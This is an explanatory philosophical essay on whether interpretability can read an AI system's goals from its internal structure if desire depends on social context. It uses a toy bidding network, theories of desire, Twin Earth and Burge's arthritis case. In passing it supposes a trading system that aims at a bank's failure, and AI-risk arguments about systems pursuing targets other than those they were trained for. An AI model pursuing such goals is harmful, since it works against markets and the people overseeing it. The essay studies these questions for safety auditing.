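# Whether an AI system's goals can be read from its internal structure, given that desires depend on social context

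## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Interpretability is the practice of explaining what AI systems do in terms that people can understand. In one branch, researchers examine the numbers that a trained system stores and computes, and try to work out what they represent. Grzankowski, in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, contrasts this "inner" approach with the "black-box" approach, which relies on behaviour. Much of the appeal of the inner approach is safety. If a system's goals are somewhere in its internal structure, a careful enough examination ought to find them, perhaps before the system acts on them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, lists knowledge of a system's goals and plans among the possible benefits of this research.

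Externalism, a view in the philosophy of mind, casts doubt on whether an AI system's goals can be read from its internal structure. It holds that what a person wants depends partly on things outside them, such as their surroundings, their past and the institutions they live among. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could want a promotion in a world without jobs. If the same holds for AI systems, two of them could be internally identical and still want different things, and examining only their internal structure would not reveal the difference.

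### One program, two copies

Suppose the makers of an auction-bidding program train it and then run two copies. Copy A bids on a live exchange, where the "credits" in its account are money because the exchange pays them out in currency. Copy B bids in a closed game, where the "credits" in its account are points that nobody can spend and that vanish when the game ends. The game's designers ensure that B receives exactly the same inputs as A. Does A want money, and does B?

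Both copies are neural networks, which compute their outputs through many rounds of simple arithmetic. Here the inputs are the estimated value of a lot, the standing bid and the credits left, and the output is a bid. In each round, the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next round. The intermediate numbers, which the network computes anew for each input, are called activations.

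A toy version with a single unit shows the difference between weights and activations. Suppose the unit multiplies the estimated value of a lot by a weight of 0.8 and the standing bid by a weight of −1, then adds the results. For a lot worth 500 with a standing bid of 300, the activation is 0.8 × 500 − 300 = 100. This is positive, so the program raises the bid. For a lot worth 350 with the same standing bid, the activation is −20, so the program drops out. The weights are the same in both cases. Large networks have billions of weights, and a single weight seldom has a function as simple as "pay at most 80 per cent of the value".

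The network starts with more or less random weights. A training algorithm scores its bids in practice auctions, for example by the credits left at the end, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score. After training, the weights no longer change. A and B come from the same round of training, so they share their weights and their training history. Since they also get the same inputs, they have the same activations at every step and place the same bids, assuming nothing in the arithmetic is random. Any difference between them is in their surroundings.

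### What it means for the inside to fix the rest

Weights and activations are intrinsic properties of a network, which means that the network has them whatever its surroundings are. Mass is also intrinsic, but weight in the everyday sense is extrinsic. An astronaut on the moon has the same mass as on Earth but loses most of her weight, because weight depends on what is pulling at her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives a test from the philosopher David Lewis. A perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, but duplicates in different surroundings can differ in their extrinsic ones. A and B are duplicates as far as their computing goes, so having a weight of 0.8 is intrinsic to each of them, while earning money for its owner is extrinsic to A. Activations are intrinsic by this test too, because they are facts about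 the network's own state, even though an outside input sets them off.

Some relational properties are intrinsic, although many writers use "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic", mostly without harm. Having longer legs than arms depends on how two parts of one body relate, and a duplicate of that body would have the property too. The same is true of a network whose first layer holds larger weights than its last. The relations that matter for A and B are relations to things outside the system.

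Philosophers say that facts of one kind supervene on facts of another kind when there cannot be a difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last microphysical detail. Her copy must have the same shapes and colours in the same places, because those supervene on the physical make-up of the canvas. But it might sell for a different price, and El Greco did not paint it, so price and authorship do not supervene on the canvas's physical make-up.

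Applied to AI systems, the claim that the inside fixes the wants comes out as follows. Write W for a system's weights, a for its whole run of activations and D for what it wants. Then for any two possible systems x and y:

if W(x) = W(y) and a(x) = a(y), then D(x) = D(y).

The two bidding programs meet the claim's "if" condition, so anyone who accepts the claim must hold that A and B want the same thing or that neither wants anything. Someone who thinks A wants money while B wants only points therefore has to reject it. Because the claim concerns what is possible rather than what usually happens, a single counterexample would refute it.

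The claim allows two networks with quite different weights to want the same thing. It also doesn't imply that anyone could read a system's wants from its weights, even if the weights determine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even when one set of facts fixes another with logical necessity, people may be unable to discover the connection by reasoning alone.

The word "depends" also needs defining, because dependence can be causal or constitutive. The bidding program depends causally on society, since people built the training algorithm, ran the practice auctions and chose to score the results in credits. This kind of dependence is no obstacle to finding goals in the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates the difference with two examples. Radiation can cause cancer, but having cancer is still an internal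 physical state, and a pathologist can find it without knowing about the radiation. A mosquito bite depends constitutively on a mosquito, because having come from a mosquito is part of what it is to be a mosquito bite. If a surgeon made a mark on the skin that matched a real bite in every internal respect, it would still not be a mosquito bite.

Many social facts depend on more than the people and objects they concern. Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, mentions owning, which is at least partly a legal matter and rests on the decisions and practices of a community. Scanning a reader and her book would therefore not show whether she owns it. Hunter uses owning as an analogy for believing, but adds that believing cannot depend on a community in this way, because it must have existed before any such practices. The analogy therefore doesn't justify assuming that wanting works like owning,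 and that claim needs its own argument.

Is A's desire for money, if it has one, more like a cancer or a mosquito bite? Suppose A had come about by accident, with the same weights, in a world where the exchange and the people who honour its credits had never existed. If its internal state would still have been a desire for money, we could in principle read that desire from the weights. Otherwise we couldn't, even with better instruments. So dependence on social context threatens the project of reading goals from structure only if the dependence is constitutive.

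### Wanting that something be so

Philosophers usually treat desire as a propositional attitude, a state directed at a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Belief is also a propositional attitude, so someone can believe that it is raining or want it to be raining, and these are different attitudes with the same content (the proposition).

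Everyday talk about wanting tends to leave vague which proposition someone wants to be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a woman called Nora wants tea. She might want to drink a cup or merely to have one, and she might want this soon or just some day. These are different states of affairs, and presumably what would satisfy her is drinking a cup soon. "The program wants credits" is vague in the same way. It might mean that the program wants the number in its account to go up, the account to hold more money, or its owner to be richer.

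Getting both the attitude and the proposition right matters a great deal for safety. Chalmers gives the example of a dangerous outcome such as an earthquake or a war. A system that believes the outcome has occurred is very different from one that has it as a goal. Suppose an auditor finds that a trading system's activations strongly and repeatedly represent the failure of a certain bank. If the system believes that the bank has failed, the auditor should check whether it has, and correct the data if it hasn't. If the system is aiming at the bank's failure, the auditor should cut off its access to the market. Correcting the data would then be useless or worse, because a system that learned the bank was still standing would keep working toward its failure. Finding the right concepts is also not enough, since, as Chalmers notes, *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents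 *Don't kill humans*.

On the most widely held view, a desire differs from a belief with the same content in how it relates to action. Chalmers's version of the belief-desire-action principle holds that a system desires p, roughly, if its actions would bring about p if its beliefs were true. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes a similar formula from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), stated in terms of how someone is disposed to act. People use something like this principle all the time to predict what others will do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at the party, so anyone who knows this will predict that he stays at home.

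The proviso about true beliefs matters when an agent acts on a false one. Suppose copy A pays 390 credits for a painting that it values at 500, and the painting is a fake. The purchase loses credits, but it would have gained them if A's estimate had been right, so under the principle it is evidence that A desires credits. If we went by results alone, we would have to conclude that A wanted a loss. Chalmers thinks that some version of the principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are, so he expects it to hold for AI systems whose psychology is otherwise unlike ours.

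It does not settle what A and B want, though. Both act in ways that increase the number in an account. Increasing that number makes money on the exchange but not in the game, so the same bids have different effects. This difference alone doesn't show that A wants money and B doesn't, because A's bids also lengthen the exchange's transaction log and slightly warm the server room, and nobody supposes that A wants those things. We could single out the money by adding that A *believes* its credits are money, but then the same question arises about the belief, since B has the same internal states.

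Desires can be standing or occurrent, and the difference affects where a researcher should look. Someone may want a new pair of skates for three months but think about them only now and then. For most of that time the desire is standing, and it becomes occurrent when it plays a part in what the person thinks, feels or does. (Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real desires, and that the rest are dispositions to produce them.) Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode standing attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones. When the exchange closes for the night and copy A sits idle, it has no activations, so any desire it still has must be in the weights. A researcher who looks only at activations will find only the desires that the day's inputs have made occurrent.

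### Four questions in one

"Does the program want money?" packs several questions together, and an answer to one of them often gets taken for an answer to another.

The first question is whether the system has a state that guides what it does. This is easy to check for the toy unit, because changing the 0.8 to 0.5 makes the program give up on lots it used to pursue. Checking a real network is much harder but involves the same general kind of work. Some philosophers would object to moving from this question to desire. Hunter denies that beliefs and desires are entities inside a person, and holds that a statement about what someone believes describes how that person is placed in the world.

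Is that state a desire? A thermostat has a setting that guides the heating, and Chalmers is willing to credit it with the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees, while allowing that it may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense. "Goal" is the safer word because it doesn't presuppose a mind. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a forum post on AI risk, uses "wants" in a similarly undemanding sense, for any AI that brings about some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and expressly makes no claim about the AI's internal states. Bau (2026) uses a far more demanding sense in denying that AI could do people's wanting for them. On Bau's account, a plant "wants" sunlight but has no authority to decide what matters. Whether A's wants should count for anything is a separate question from whether it has any.

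Suppose that A does have a desire. The two copies make it hard to say what the desire is for, and we can be quite sure that a state is a desire while having no idea what it is a desire for. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes an approach on which a system has a propositional attitude only if it has an information-carrying state that can affect behaviour, has content and plays the right role. These conditions are separate, and evidence for one is not yet evidence for the others.

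The last question is whether an observer can find out what a system's goals are. For people this is fairly theoretical, because nobody has a complete record of anyone's brain. Chalmers observes that researchers can have near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system, but they lack a complete theory for getting from those facts to attitudes. As a long-term aim, he proposes a "thought logging" system that would take facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps its environment, and produce a running list of its attitudes. His sample log, for a chess player, opens with the goal of winning the game. The log for copy A might open with "Goal: I have more", followed by a blank. A logger that takes in only weights and activations has to fill that blank with the same word for A and B. "Money" looks wrong for B, "points" looks wrong for A, and "credits" only repeats the label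 on the account.

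## What makes an internal state a desire

Suppose an auditor examines copy A and finds a unit that responds to the credits left in the account. When she reduces the unit's activity, the program starts to overspend. She has found a state that guides what the program does, but whether it is a desire depends on what desires are, which philosophers disagree about. She would need to check quite different things under different theories, including some outside the network.

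### Acting, feeling, judging, attending

Most philosophers explain desire in terms of action. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this a dogma, because many rely on it and few defend it in detail. In its simplest form, to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that fits this definition, Janet craves a mango but has none at home and won't go shopping just now. She isn't trying to get one, but she is disposed to, and she would if it were more convenient. However, the definition wrongly implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, because she is disposed to act so as to stutter.

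The usual repair adds belief to the definition, so that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p. This handles the stutter but not an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way, though he does not want to double-fault. Some philosophers, including Millikan and Papineau, therefore define a desire by its function, which is to produce actions that satisfy it. A belief about double faults does not have the function of causing them. If functions come from a history of selection, an auditor who accepts this definition has to know how the state arose as well as what it does.

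The belief clause is hard to satisfy even without the appeal to history. Suppose the exchange starts paying a bonus in credits to bidders who drop out early. A program disposed to do whatever it believes will gain credits would start dropping out early once it was told about the bonus. Copy A receives only the value of the lot, the standing bid and its balance, so it could not be told and would go on bidding as before. Its disposition therefore looks closer to the stutter than to Janet's craving.

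Other philosophers think feeling matters more than action. Galen Strawson imagines creatures that have never been able to act but can be pleased or displeased, and they seem to have desires. This suggests that to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe that p, and displeased when you believe that not-p. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, objects with the case of Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again. The idea appeals to her because she doesn't know whether she ever will, and she would lose interest if she learned the answer either way, so she has the desire without the disposition. Smithies concludes that the disposition should concern imagination rather than belief: someone who desires p tends to find p pleasing when they imagine it, or its absence displeasing when they imagine that.

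This version covers Charlotte, but it looks harder to apply to animals that want things and may not imagine them. Another worry is that if satisfied desires cause pleasure, as some philosophers hold, then desire and pleasure are distinct, as any cause is from its effect. An auditor faces a more basic problem, because pleasure is a conscious feeling, and Chalmers thinks it is harder to get from computational facts to consciousness than to attitudes. A unit that becomes active when things go well might register pleasure or merely track success.

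An older view, perhaps held by Socrates, is that to want something is to think it good. It fits a parent who goes to a school meeting simply because she judges that she should. David Lewis argued that this view conflicts with decision theory. Suppose a rational agent wants p exactly as much as she believes p to be good, so that V(p) = P(p is good). Learning that p has happened may change P(p is good), but it can't change V(p), because decision theory already calculates the value of p on the supposition that p is true. The two stay equal only if P(p is good, given p) = P(p is good), and some further piece of news will generally make these probabilities differ. Several philosophers have answered Lewis by reformulating the thesis. Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid his argument by treating desire as an appearance of goodness, closer to perception than to belief.

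Rats are a problem for both versions, because they seem to want to get away from cats but probably don't represent anything as good. Language models, networks trained to predict text, raise the opposite problem. They have processed so much writing about what is good that an auditor would expect to find representations of goodness whether or not the model wants anything, just as a historian can represent what the Spartans admired without admiring it. The auditor would need to find the system's own evaluation, and it is hard to see what would distinguish it from those other representations except its effect on action.

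T. M. Scanlon proposes that someone desires p when the thought of p keeps occurring to them in a favourable light, so that their attention goes insistently to considerations in favour of p. This describes Nora, whose mind keeps returning to tea, but it fits Katie, a football fan who wants Ohio State to win, less well. Her attention goes to any news of the game and anyone discussing it, and hardly any of this is a reason for wanting the win. The word "attention" can also mislead an auditor, because language models contain a mechanism called self-attention, which updates the numbers for one word using information from earlier words. It operates on every text, so strong self-attention to the word "credits" doesn't show that anything draws the model toward reasons for having credits.

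### Reward and learning

Timothy Schroeder began with the brain rather than the concept of desire. He argues that the reward system, which releases dopamine, is the common cause of the actions and pleasures, and some of the shifts of attention, that we associate with desire. On his account, this system's output is a kind of unconscious learning, so to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. *Desire's Own Reasons* summarises a later formulation by Arpaly and Schroeder, in which someone desires a thing when their reward system constitutes it as a reward.

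Carolyn Morillo identifies the activity of the reward system with pleasure, and hence with desire. But rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without involving the system. Schroeder argues that the science of reinforcement reveals what reward is, and that being rewarded is being given something one desires, so the science must also reveal what desire is. A review of his *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out a gap in this argument. A reward in the ordinary sense is something a person deserves or knowingly works for, and a reinforcement signal need not be either.

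Schroeder's theory explains how a desire can persist through changes of mood. A sleepy parent may do less for her child than she would when wide awake, but she doesn't want the child's welfare any less. The theory treats action and feeling as only effects of desire, so they can vary while the desire stays the same. More awkwardly, it implies that a creature that can neither move nor feel could still desire sunny days, provided that its representations of them drove the right sort of learning.

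Reinforcement learning is also a method of training AI systems, so Schroeder's theory might seem the easiest to apply to them. The bidding program's training in practice auctions is an example, and one simple form of the adjustment to its weights is

new weight = old weight + η × (R − b) × g

where R is the score, b is the average score so far, g measures how far raising this weight would favour the actions just taken, and η is a small step size. Suppose the bidding program finishes a practice auction with 120 credits, against an average of 100. If g is 0.5 and η is 0.001, the weight goes up by 0.001 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.01, say from 0.79 to 0.80.

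The developers' scoring code produces the R in this formula, and the training algorithm uses it. R is not one of the network's weights or activations. When training ends, the developers deploy the weights and stop running the scoring code and the training algorithm. Copies A and B have their balance as an input, but changes in the balance no longer change the weights. On Schroeder's theory, then, neither copy seems to desire anything, however hard it bids. People differ because their reward systems are inside their heads and keep working.

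If a system has desires only while a training algorithm is attached, the desires disappear when developers detach the algorithm, even though the network's weights stay the same, as do its activations for the same inputs. If the algorithm isn't part of the system, the network loses its desires without any internal change. If the algorithm is part of the system, the desires belonged to a larger system that the developers took apart. In either case, an auditor with only the deployed weights couldn't find a desire, though she might find the effects of earlier desires on those weights.

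A deployed network might still qualify in two ways. First, it may still learn in some way after its weights stop changing. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that language models often do better at a question after a few examples in the prompt, because their activations adapt to the examples. They are defending the claim that such models can have beliefs. To extend the point to desire, an auditor would have to find a state that registers success at earlier attempts and changes later ones. Second, the theory could be revised so that desires lie in the reward a system expects rather than the reward it receives. A network could keep an estimate of expected reward in its weights after the scoring code is gone.

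### Having enough of the features, or lacking what one needs

On mixed theories, no single feature is essential to desire. Someone desires p if they have enough of the usual signs, such as acting for p, taking pleasure in it, thinking it good and attending to reasons for it. These theories easily accommodate Barbara, another of Smithies's characters, who is too depressed to enjoy a game but asks the bartender not to change the channel. She lacks one of the signs but has others. The theories give very little guidance about systems with an unusual mixture of signs, such as a program that pursues an outcome tirelessly but feels nothing, because they rarely include a full list of signs or a threshold for having enough of them. On the functionalist version, the auditor looks for an internal state that plays enough of the right causal roles. On the interpretationist version, a system has a desire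 if it is best interpreted as having it, so she need not find any particular internal state.

In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, Hunter denies that wanting is essentially mental. On this account, to want something is to lack it and need it, and what a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A dry wheel wants grease in the same sense that a drowning person wants air. The account easily explains how Sarah can want protein without knowing she is short of it or having any inclination to get it. A second scoop of ice cream is harder to explain, since people want one without seeming to need it. Hunter replies that everybody needs a little joy at times. That may be true, but it stretches "need" so far that saying wanting requires needing risks becoming empty.

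If Hunter is right, copy A may want up-to-date prices for the lots it bids on, even if no unit represents them and nothing in the program seeks them. To establish this, the auditor would have to know what a bidding program is for, which is a fact about the people who make and use it. Wanting would then depend on social context from the start, at least for artefacts. But knowing what a system wants would be of little use for predicting what it will do. Hunter holds that a want is neither a disposition nor a cause of action, and that people act on what they know or believe about their wants. An auditor worried about safety would have to look for the system's beliefs about its wants instead.

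| Theory | What an auditor would have to find | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A state that leads to whatever actions the system believes will bring about p | Internal; partly historical if functions define desire |
| Pleasure | Pleasure in imagining p or believing that p | Internal, with no agreed test |
| Seeming good | The system's own evaluation of p as good | Internal |
| Attention | A repeated pull toward considerations in favour of p | Internal |
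| Reward | Representations of p that drive learning | Internal in animals; usually historical in trained networks |
| Mixed | Enough of the usual signs | Internal roles, or behaviour as a whole |
| Lacking and needing | What the system is for, what a good one needs and what this one lacks | Partly environmental |

The last column concerns only what makes a state a desire, not what it is a desire for.

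### Language models and agents

Most of these theories involve representing things, acting, or both. In the preprint of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they think it is an open question whether the models have robust dispositions to act. One of their main examples of internal representation comes from a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes trained on its activations, researchers identified the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

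The published version keeps these conclusions, but its introduction omits the preprint's statement that a language model with both internal representations and dispositions to act would have beliefs and desires. The omission leaves room for further conditions on having them.

Some evidence for dispositions to act comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. The published version of their paper also considers coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as file systems and code editors. These agents break a large task into parts, write code, test it and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural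 to describe them as wanting to meet the user's specification.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a mix of training, system instructions and user requests rather than a coherent set of desires. The first reason seems weak, because people also come to want things that others ask them to do. The second applies only to agents that keep no record between sessions. The third is more serious and is close to what Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the gravest threat, that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

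They suggest two replies to this. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and the next wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The difference matters to an auditor because desires that last for a session would show up in the activations that the prompt produces, while a goal common to all sessions should have left some trace in the weights.

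### Wanting without a mind

Some writers on AI risk avoid most of these disputes by using "wants" in an undemanding, "behaviorist" sense, in which a system wants something if it keeps returning to the same target after each obstacle. They argue that a system must want something in this sense to succeed at long tasks. The world is too unpredictable to plan a large project completely in advance, and a system that abandoned its target after every setback would never finish. The target might not be the one the developers trained for, just as evolution favoured people who had many descendants, and those people invented contraception.

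Critics of this argument reply that a system can be good at answering "what would maximise X?" without wanting X. The same system may answer just as well about Y, which suggests a general skill at working out consequences. If people can change what the system "wants" by changing the question, they have little to fear from its wants, and arguments about AI risk assume that they can't change them this way. Similarly, a chess program plays towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, but it does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

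Defenders of the behaviorist sense can answer that the boundary of the system should include more than the model. If a second program keeps asking the model the question and carries out its answers, the two together will return to the target after each setback. This seems right, but the target is then in the second program's instructions, perhaps in plain English, so an auditor should look there. The model's weights might be the same whatever those instructions were.

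Chalmers also wants to avoid the dispute about minds, but he keeps the idea that systems represent things. He proposes describing AI systems with "generalized propositional attitudes", which include ordinary beliefs and desires as well as simpler states that don't require a mind. The thermostat's goal of 70 degrees and its representation that the temperature is now 60 are both states of the simpler kind. Map-like representations in a mouse's brain count too, although no sentence captures them neatly. An auditor can then look for goals and use them to explain and predict behaviour without first deciding whether the system is conscious or understands anything.

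Chalmers separates the question of whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires from what he calls non-mentalistic interpretability. He suspects that disputes about this question are partly verbal, because there are several notions close to each of these words. But the answer may still matter to whether an AI system can be harmed. Goldstein and Levinstein note that on one important account, what can harm a being depends on whether its desires are satisfied, and few people would think that opening a window could harm a thermostat. Chalmers also accepts that defining the conditions for having generalized attitudes will take work.

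The proposal also doesn't settle what a system's goal is, because the same wiring can fit more than one goal. Suppose someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, so that its sensor reads 70 degrees while the rest of the room stays at 60 and the heating remains off. The thermostat has failed if its goal is for the room to be at 70 degrees, but it has succeeded if its goal is for the sensor to be at 70.

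## How the object of a desire can depend on surroundings and history

A thermostat's wiring doesn't determine whether its goal is a warm room or a warm sensor. Externalists look for the answer outside the system. Their two best-known arguments are about people, and mostly about their beliefs, but both apply to desires with little change.

### Water and Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made one of these arguments in papers from 1973 and 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in everything people can see, touch or taste. A clear liquid that people there call "water" fills its rivers and runs from its taps, but it isn't H₂O. It has a quite different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. Ada lives on Earth, and a woman just like her lives on Twin Earth.

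The two women use the word "water" for different liquids. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) support this by pointing out that we on Earth can truly say there is no water on Twin Earth, only something that looks like it, and people on Twin Earth can truly say the same about Earth. The women have no beliefs about chemistry, so such beliefs can't explain the difference. It also seems wrong to say that "water" changed its meaning once chemists had done their work, since they discovered that *water* is H₂O. The difference comes from which liquid people on each planet had been calling "water" all along.

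Suppose Ada is thirsty and wants water. If someone tricks her into drinking XYZ, she will be content, but she won't have got what she wanted, any more than a collector who is happy with an undetected forgery. Ada and her twin probably both want whatever will quench their thirst too, but the argument needs only one desire that they don't share. For example, if Ada wants to find out what water is made of, an analysis of XYZ would not satisfy her desire, though it would satisfy her twin's.

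### Arthritis and deference

Putnam also noticed that people often rely on experts to settle what their words refer to, which philosophers call deference. A gardener who can't tell a beech from an elm can still want a beech hedge. If the nursery sends elms, it has sent the wrong trees, even if she never finds out. Her desire is for beeches because she uses "beech" to mean whatever tree experts mean by it.

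Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, gives the community a much larger role in this. The argument begins with a man who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor, she explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

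We then imagine that the man's life had gone the same way up to the moment he spoke to the doctor. He has the same body, pains and dispositions, and he has heard and uttered the same sounds. The only difference is in how other people talk. In this second community, doctors use the word "arthritis", and dictionaries define it, to cover other ailments too, including the one in his thigh.

Burge argues that the man in the second community has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis in his community, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief from the first man's, and a true one. Burge notes that the patient could have died as soon as he had spoken, so the difference doesn't depend on what the doctor says next.

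According to *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Burge takes such cases to show the same thing about desires. Suppose each man wants all of his "arthritis" treated, and a doctor cures the inflammation in his joints but not the ailment in his thigh. The first man has got what he wanted, although he may not realise it until someone corrects him. The second man hasn't, because the thigh ailment was part of what he wanted treated.

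According to the review of *Foundations of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Burge holds that thoughts are in the head and only what makes them the thoughts they are is partly outside it. Similarly, a mosquito bite is on the skin, but it is a mosquito bite only because a mosquito caused it. The reviewer therefore finds Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" misleading, and it does encourage the conclusion that the two men's desires are outside them. Because what makes a desire the one it is can be partly external, an auditor might find the right internal state and still be unable to tell which desire it was.

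### The argument, premise by premise

Both cases fit the following argument:

1. Two systems could have all the same intrinsic properties while their physical or social surroundings differed.
2. In some such pairs, the beliefs that the two systems express in the same words have different contents.
3. When beliefs differ in this way, desires that involve the same concepts differ too.
4. Desires with different contents are different desires.
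5. So two systems could have all the same intrinsic properties and different desires. In other words, desires are not fixed by intrinsic properties.

Twin Earth is a slightly awkward example because the argument requires exact duplicates. Human bodies are mostly water, so Ada and her twin can't match molecule for molecule. The arthritis case avoids this problem, and so do neural networks, since their weights can be copied exactly.

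Burge's patient must never have heard anything that counted for or against his use of the word "arthritis", but a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, probably including medical pages and dictionaries. If a community defined the word differently, its dictionaries would differ, and a model trained on them would probably end up with different weights. Identical models in different communities are still possible, but in practice much of a model's social surroundings will have affected its weights.

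The second premise, that the beliefs differ, is the most disputed. One objection is that the patient uses the word "arthritis" for a private concept, which covers thighs as well as joints, and never had the public concept. On this reading, he was right about his thigh and wrong only about what the word means. His counterpart in the other community has the same private concept, so the two men believe and want the same things.

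The patient's reaction to being corrected in Burge's story provides an answer to this. If he had been using a private concept, the doctor would only have taught him how other people use the word "arthritis". He could have replied that he still had in his thigh what *he* calls arthritis, and he would have had no reason to ask what else might be wrong with it. Instead, he accepts that he was wrong about his health, which makes sense only if he meant the disease that doctors mean.

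This seems right for people who accept correction as the patient does. Someone who kept using the word his own way after reading the dictionary might well have a different concept. So the community helps determine what the patient wants because he is ready to defer to it. That readiness is inside him, and his counterpart has it too, but they defer to different people.

The case also depends on the patient's mistake being about meaning. If "arthritis occurs only in joints" is a medical finding rather than a definition, perhaps the two communities mean the same disease and disagree about where it can occur. Burge stipulates that the dictionary definitions differ, but a critic may doubt that dictionaries separate meaning from medical opinion so neatly. In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey claims that the argument doesn't come close to showing what both internalists and externalists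 have taken it to show.

The step from belief to desire is easier to defend, because beliefs and desires have to work together. Ada turns on the tap because she wants water and believes that the tap will give her water. If her belief were about H₂O but her desire were for any clear, drinkable liquid, she would need a further belief to connect them, and people don't seem to need one.

Defenders of narrow content may reject the premise that desires with different contents are different desires. The twins turn their taps for what looks like the same reason, so perhaps they share a desire in some sense that ordinary reports don't capture. The argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what people want as we usually describe it in a public language.

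The story also does not show that every desire depends on surroundings. Both patients want the pain in their thighs to stop, and nothing in the story suggests that these desires differ. *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014) holds that *many* kinds of mental state depend on relations to the physical environment, and only in some cases on relations to the social one.

### What a state is for

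If Ada woke up on Twin Earth tomorrow, she would presumably still want H₂O, at least for a while. This suggests that her past matters at least as much as her present surroundings. Some theories make history central, and Ruth Millikan's work since the 1980s has been especially influential. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) summarises the general approach, known as teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by its function, and usually explains function by natural selection. The heart's function is to pump blood, because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their function, because the thumping didn't help animals survive. Similarly, a cat can represent birds because earlier cats with this ability ate better and had more kittens.

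On a theory of this kind, the object of a desire is roughly whatever outcome the desire has the function of bringing about. This helps identify the goal of the bidding program, whose bids add credits to an account but also lengthen a log and warm the server room. Only the credits affected its scores in the practice auctions, so only they help explain why it has its current weights. But copies A and B come from the same training, so on this theory they have the same goal, even though A's credits are money and B's are points. On a theory based on present institutions, they could have different goals. Two externalists could therefore agree that A's internal structure doesn't determine what A wants but disagree about whether B wants the same thing.

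Natural selection can't fully explain what desires are for, because people want iPads, which played no part in human evolution. A natural reply is that learning also selects, and much faster. Another worry, which Cappelen and Dever take from Jerry Fodor, is that selection may not determine a single content. If all the flies in a frog's environment are small, dark flying things and vice versa, its ancestors would have done equally well by representing either.

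Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987) is a harder case. Swampman is a creature who comes into existence by chance and matches a living person molecule for molecule. He walks to a tap, says he is thirsty and drinks. But he has no ancestors and no past, so selection hasn't given any of his states a function. If content requires such a function, he doesn't want water or anything else, which Cappelen and Dever call "an arguably bad result".

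Someone could accept the result and compare Swampman's thirst to the surgeon's imitation of a mosquito bite. But it is easier to accept that the surgeon's mark isn't a bite than that Swampman doesn't want water. If he begged for water, it would be strange to refuse him on the ground that he didn't want any.

The same problem arises for networks if two files are identical but have different origins. One contains the weights of the bidding program after training. The other contains the output of a random digit generator that happens to match those weights exactly. This won't happen in practice, since even for a thousand 16-bit weights the odds against it are about 2^16,000 to one. But the claim that a system's internal structure determines what it wants is about what is possible, so an improbable case can still test it.

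The trained program and the chance-made program place the same bids when run on the same auctions. On a purely historical theory, the trained program has credits as its goal and the chance-made program has no goal at all. That difference should not reassure an auditor, because the chance-made program would outbid its rivals just as often. Defenders of the theory can reply that they use it to identify what a state is for, not to predict what it will do next. For example, a heart that formed by chance could keep someone alive without that being its function.

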